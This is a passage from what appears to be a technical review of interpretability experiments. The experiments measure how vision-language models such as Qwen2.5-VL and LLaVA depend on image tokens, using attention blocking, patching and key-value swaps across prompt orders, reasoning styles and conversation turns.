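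Missing attention sinks probably contribute to the fall, but Fan and colleagues traced a loss of only a few points to sinks in the same model, on a different benchmark. A better explanation may be that paired patching misses information common to both images. As Heimersheim and Nanda note, patching finds only states involved in processing the difference between the two inputs. Both images in a recognition pair contain a single coloured shape. If the final position gets the information that there is a picture with a shape in it from the text tokens, their states provide it equally well whichever image they come from. Blocking would then remove information that paired patching leaves intact.

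Kaduri and colleagues got apologies from the model when they hid the image only from the instruction tokens, which fits the same pattern. LLaVA's text tokens may be necessary for starting the search, while the image tokens supply the shape. To test this, an experimenter could hide the image from LLaVA's text tokens and then patch in text states from a run on a picture of a different shape. If the model again names the shape in the original image, the text tokens had been supplying something the two pictures share.

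### The tokens left open

Salazar and colleagues defined the text tokens as the natural-language words of the prompt. They excluded the template tokens from both patching and blocking so that each group would have a clear meaning. But the template tokens come after the image and can relay information from it.

On natural relations, hiding the image from the text tokens lowered performance by 34.9 points, but hiding the text tokens from the final position lowered it by only 1.5. If the information went from the image to the text and then to the final position, blocking either step should have a similar effect. The paper suggests that the information may travel through the template tokens instead, or that the model may switch to the direct pathway, and leaves the question to future work.

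The same gap affects their main finding about recognition, though they do not discuss this. When the text tokens carried the second image's object, the template tokens could still attend to the first image, so an answer that followed the first image may have reached the final position through the template tokens. In that case, the final position would not have been getting the object's name from the image tokens. This would explain why hiding the image from the final position did no harm, without assuming any fallback.

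Information may take a detour through other tokens when the direct pathway is blocked. In the experiments by Gandikota and colleagues on Qwen3-VL-8B, the tokens between the question's last word and the final position, most of them template tokens, carried enough information to replace the direct pathway almost completely. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) also cites earlier work on special tokens that store and redistribute global information. However, the image tokens still mattered late in the network, which leaves fewer layers for a detour, though a detour through one template token takes only two layers.

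The finding about relations is safer. There too, the template tokens could attend to the first image, so any information they passed on would have favoured the image's answer. The model still gave the text's answer in more than 90% of pairs.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe a more precise method, path patching, which changes only what one component receives from another. An experimenter could let only the final position attend to the second image's tokens, while the template and text tokens still attend to the first. If the model then names the second object, the final position takes the name directly from the image. A simpler version would add one block to the existing experiment, preventing the final position from attending to the image. Suppose the image shows a square, the patched text states come from a run on an image of a circle, and the model normally answers "square". If it switches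 to "circle" under the block, the direct pathway was carrying the square. If it still answers "square", the template tokens were able to carry it.

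## How dependence changes with the prompt and during generation

The effect of blocking attention to the image depends on which other tokens can supply the same information, and this varies with the prompt. An attention edge may be necessary for one prompt but not another, or only at certain points in the answer. A null result therefore applies only to the condition tested.

### Question before or after the image

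Abhinandan and colleagues also ran their blocking experiment on Qwen3-VL-8B with the question before the image, using the same 250 yes/no items. These are the changes in accuracy for both orders:

| Hidden from the final position | Question after the image | Question before the image |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy) | 0.588 | 0.576 |
| The image | 0.000 | −0.096 |
| The question | −0.056 | +0.004 |
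| A random span of text | −0.008 | +0.004 |

Moving the question reversed the result. The loss was 0.096 (95% interval 0.040 to 0.152), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The random span is a fair control for the question but not for the image, which takes up about 2,300 positions in this model's prompts, compared with about 65 for all the text.

The causal mask explains much of the reversal. A question placed before the image can't attend to it and so can't relay its information, leaving only the image tokens and the few tokens after them as sources.

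The +0.004 is harder to interpret because, as Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge, relay tokens can carry the question's content past such a block. When the question comes first, the possible relays include the whole image, and the image tokens do take up information from the question. Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 75% of the full benchmark correctly in this order (79% in the other), so the question must have reached the final position. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the final position makes little use of a question that comes before the image, but the null result may be due to relays. Part of the loss from hiding the image may also come from losing question information carried by the image tokens. An experimenter could test this by stopping the image tokens from attending to the question and repeating both blocks.

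When the question came first, the team also tried a wider block that hid the image from the relay tokens as well as the final position. This lowered accuracy by 0.204, to about 0.37. Guessing gives about 0.5, so missing information can't be the only cause of the drop, and the team treats this result only as corroboration.

The order of the image and question also affects accuracy when nothing is blocked. *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models* (Gupta and Gandelsman, 2026) found that three models scored 6 to 26 points higher with the image first. Copying hidden states from the image-first run into the question-first run restored accuracy when done in a band of middle layers, but had almost no effect in early layers. Abhinandan and colleagues found a similar gap in four of five models, all but Gemma-3-27B. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "Yes" to everything when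 the question came first. Any block could easily give a null result in a model in that state, because its answer already doesn't depend on the image.

### Direct and step-by-step answers

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* examines how much a model still depends on the image while it writes its answer. Its main model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, has 64 layers. The researchers hid the image from the header that opens the model's turn and from the generated tokens, then measured the resulting drop in accuracy, called the knockout loss. The baseline was otherwise identical. If the question tokens could not read the image in the blocked run, they could not read it in the baseline either, so the loss measures only the added effect of hiding the image from the header and generated tokens.

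In one task, the model counted the shapes of a given colour in a drawing of six or seven shapes. When it gave only the answer, hiding the image from the header or the generated tokens caused no observed loss of accuracy, whichever layer the blocking started at. Hiding the image from the question tokens lowered accuracy unless the blocking started after about layer 44.

The result was different when the prompt asked for up to 120 words of step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Hiding the image from the whole reply then lowered accuracy on a set of 50 drawings by 24 or 28 points, depending on the batch settings, which changed some of the generated text. The loss was about a third smaller when the block started after 32 tokens, and slight when it started after 64.

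The instruction to reason did not cause the loss on its own, since there was no loss when the researchers kept the instruction but made the reply begin with "Answer:". The two formats showed the same contrast on TallyQA, a set of counting questions about photographs. Reasoning didn't make the unblocked model more accurate there, and under the block it made the model less accurate than an ordinary direct answer. The question tokens apparently held enough information for a correct answer, but the model often failed to reach it after starting a description without access to the image. The two formats also differ in length and amount of computation, so the researchers don't attribute the difference to reasoning itself.

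Other experiments also suggest that longer outputs depend more on the image. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) deleted the image tokens after a chosen layer, which harmed longer answers and captions more than single-token answers. Within a long answer, dependence on the image seems greatest near the start. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) report that the contribution of image tokens drops considerably after the early part of a reasoning chain.

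### Adding the missing information to the text

An experimenter can produce a null result by giving the model a text copy of the information in the image. In the counting task, the researchers added to the prompt a list of every object's colour, shape and position, but not the count. With this list, hiding the image during step-by-step reasoning left accuracy unchanged, no matter when the block began. The same list without the colours did not have this effect, nor did unrelated text of the same length.

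Whether earlier text counts as a copy of the image's information depends on the question. In a second task, each drawing had four quadrants, and the first question asked, for example, which quadrant contained the only red triangle. The researchers supplied the correct reply, "lower_right", and then asked how many blue objects were in that quadrant. The first reply contained no colours, and hiding the image during the second answer lowered accuracy. When the supplied reply also listed the colours and shapes of the objects in the quadrant, the drop in accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy still fell when a reply of the same length listed only the shapes.

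InternVL3-14B showed the same difference between the replies. But when the information was in a separate description instead, its results for this second task were less clear than the main model's.

The pattern partly held for photographs. On GQA questions about an object's colour, hiding the image during step-by-step answers lowered performance only slightly as long as the question tokens could attend to the image. When they could not, performance dropped, but adding a description that included the colour eliminated the drop. Because this description contained the answer, the test mainly confirms that the model can use such text.

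### The same text with different hidden states

The visible text does not determine how much the model needs the image. In the quadrant task, the researchers took the first 64 tokens of the model's reasoning and had it continue from them. Before it continued, they recomputed all the hidden states of the second question and the 64 tokens, either letting the question tokens read the image or preventing them from doing so. They then hid the image from token 65 onward. The results, for 100 drawings, are percentages of correct answers:

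| Could the question tokens read the image when the model first wrote the 64 tokens? | Could they read it in the replay? | Image available after token 64 | Image hidden after token 64 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87 | 81 | 6 |
| Yes | No | 80 | 66 | 14 |
| No | Yes | 83 | 67 | 16 |
| No | No | 69 | 33 | 36 |

The first two rows use identical text, and so do the last two. In each pair, the loss was larger when the question tokens could not read the image, by 8 points in the first pair (95% interval 1 to 15) and 20 points in the second (9 to 31). Apparently the question tokens, or later tokens that read them, had stored visual information that did not appear in the text, which made the model less dependent on reading the image again.

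The written words probably matter too. Some texts in the first pair already named the colours needed for the count, while none in the second pair did.

The 36-point loss is hard to interpret as an amount of missing information. The correct counts were 0, 1 and 2 in nearly equal numbers, so always giving the same answer would also score about 33%. In 43 of the 67 wrong answers, the model said that the object from the first question was the only one in the quadrant. The comparison between the 6-point and 14-point losses is safer because both blocked scores are well above 33%. The experiment does not identify which hidden states caused the difference.

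### Replacing the image during the answer

Models take different numbers of tokens to reach the colours, so token 65 may come before them in one answer and after them in another. The researchers therefore also chose two points separately for each answer. The first was just before the model wrote the colour of any object other than the one named in the first question, and the second was just after it had written enough to determine the count.

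Hiding the image from the first point onward lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, and hiding it from the second point onward lowered it by 0.0. When the question tokens could not attend to the image, the losses were 29.0 and 1.4 percentage points. The 0.0 result comes from 85 answers, so the test could have missed a true loss of a few percentage points.

The loss at the first point could come from disturbing the model rather than from removing information it needed. To test this, the researchers replaced the image instead of hiding it. At each point, they swapped the stored keys and values at all image positions, in every layer, for those of a donor image, which was the same drawing with objects in the relevant quadrant recoloured to change the correct count. The states of all the text tokens still came from the original drawing.

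Before the colours were in the text, the swap made the model give the donor's count more often, but the researchers saw no such increase afterwards.

Unlike blocking, the swap lets the model attend to the image positions, so a missing attention sink cannot explain the changed answers. Each drawing had two donors with different counts, and each donor made its own count more common, which general confusion would not do. Two controls support this reading. Swapping in the states of the same image reproduced the original text exactly in every case checked, and recolouring an object in a different quadrant lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

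The null result after the colours appear has the same limitation as paired patching. The written colours conflicted with the donor image, and the model's answer followed the text. The image may still have contributed something too weak to change the answer.

The researchers list several other limits:

- By the second point, the model has written more text and may already have settled on an answer, so writing the colours may not be what reduced its dependence on the image.
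- The rule that locates the two points uses the true colours of the objects, and no independent annotator checked it.
- The swap and the blocks at these two points cover only Qwen2.5-VL-32B on synthetic drawings.
- Both interventions measure how sensitive the model is to a change, which may differ from how much it uses the image in an ordinary run.

### Blocking the image at one word

Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, looked at what models write when they lose access to the image in the middle of a sentence. They gave four models photographs of fruit with unrelated maths puzzles. Each reply had to begin with "The fruit in the image is" and the fruit's name, then give the answer to the puzzle in a second sentence.

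The team used two kinds of block. A "lazy" block hides the image only from the position that is producing the next word. A "total" block hides it from every position after the image, so those positions cannot relay it. These are the percentages of correctly named fruit:

| Image hidden | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
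| At the fruit's name, lazy | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, total | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| During the words before the name, total | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Hiding the image while the models wrote "The fruit in the image is" did not reduce accuracy, but hiding it at the next word eliminated a large share of each model's correct answers. A test of only the introductory words would have produced a null result in all four models.

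In both 7-billion-parameter models, the total block lowered accuracy by about 18 points more than the lazy block, which suggests that other positions relayed some of the information. In Qwen2.5-VL, the instruction came before the image and could not attend to it, so these positions must have been template tokens or words the model had just generated. The smallest model did much better under the total block than under the lazy one, even though the total block removes more information. The researchers attribute this to the kinds of wrong answers each block produced.

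The replies under the total block also show why the remaining correct answers are weak evidence of relays. LLaVA-OneVision-7B mostly guessed a common fruit. It called about three in five of all the pictures bananas, so it was right on most of the actual bananas. Qwen2.5-VL sometimes corrected itself, writing for example that the fruit was not oranges but a close-up of oranges. The block covered only one step, so the model could read the image again by the time it wrote the correction. The scorer counted the reply as correct.

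The wrong answers varied too. In about 44% of cases, Qwen2.5-VL-7B denied that there was a relevant fruit, sometimes adding that nobody had provided an image. The smallest model often named a noun from the maths puzzle, such as "cats" or "chairs", as the fruit. An accuracy score counts a denial, a wrong guess and a noun from the puzzle as the same error, although a denial may reflect how the developers trained the model to respond to missing images.

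Timing also matters for other parts of the prompt. When the researchers hid the instruction as LLaVA-OneVision-7B moved from the fruit to the puzzle, the share of replies that attempted the puzzle fell from 83.9% to 0.2%. The model named the fruit at least as well as before, because it had already named it by the time the instruction was hidden.

### Later turns of a conversation

In a conversation, later questions can require parts of the image that earlier ones did not. *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a mug and a clock. The model can answer a question about the mug without the clock, but needs the clock two turns later to answer a question about the time.

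The team tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,064 conversations with ten questions each, making the image tokens unreadable after the first turn. The model's prediction loss on the reference answers rose by an average of 0.322 nats per token, so the typical probability of an answer token fell to about 72% of its original value. But in 25.3% of the conversations, the predictions improved. Loss fell by an average of 0.222 in the quarter of conversations that depended least on the image, and rose by an average of 0.971 in the quarter that depended most. An experimenter could therefore find that blocking the image harms the same model's predictions, improves them or has no effect, depending on the conversations in the sample.

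Chen and colleagues also kept only an eighth of the image tokens, chosen by how much attention they received during the first question. Performance worsened by 0.008 nats in the first turn and 0.289 nats in the tenth. The same tokens were missing throughout, but answering later questions depended more on them.

Long reasoning between questions can increase the damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image*, tested a method that saves memory by deleting cached entries as Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking generates text. Compared with keeping every entry, the method lowered scores on questions about a chart by 8.3 points when they came first, and by 24.3 points when they followed a round of reasoning about something else. The larger drop is not quite the same effect, because the method had by then deleted 97.9% of the image's entries, more than when the chart questions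 came first.

Chen and colleagues tested whether earlier replies can replace the image by hiding the image, the replies, or both. They computed the interaction as for joint blocking, with positive values indicating redundancy. It fell from 0.164 after the first reply to 0.049 after the second and −0.115 after the third, so redundancy did not grow as the conversation went on. These figures are hard to interpret because every conversation also included a caption of the image.

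A more controlled experiment used 80 images, each with two facts that the model could be asked about. The earlier reply stated one fact and omitted the other. Stating a fact raised the correct answer's margin over a wrong one by 3.874 when the model could no longer read the image. It also reduced the benefit of reading the image by 2.215, with a reduction in 79 of the 80 images. For the omitted fact, the reply's hidden states did not reliably help, even though the model could read the image while processing the reply. A second model, Idefics3-8B, showed the same difference between stated and omitted facts.

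This seems to conflict with the replay experiment, in which hidden states did hold useful information that was missing from the text. The difference may be due to when the model processed the question. In the replay, the question tokens could attend to the image while the model was processing the question it had to answer. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model processed the reply before it received the question about the unstated fact, so nothing in particular indicated that the fact would be needed. Kaduri and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the tokens of the instruction "describe the image" stored the gist of a picture but didn't help with later questions about colours. An experimenter could test the explanation directly by putting the question about the unstated fact before the reply in half of the conversations and checking whether the reply's hidden states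 then contain the answer.
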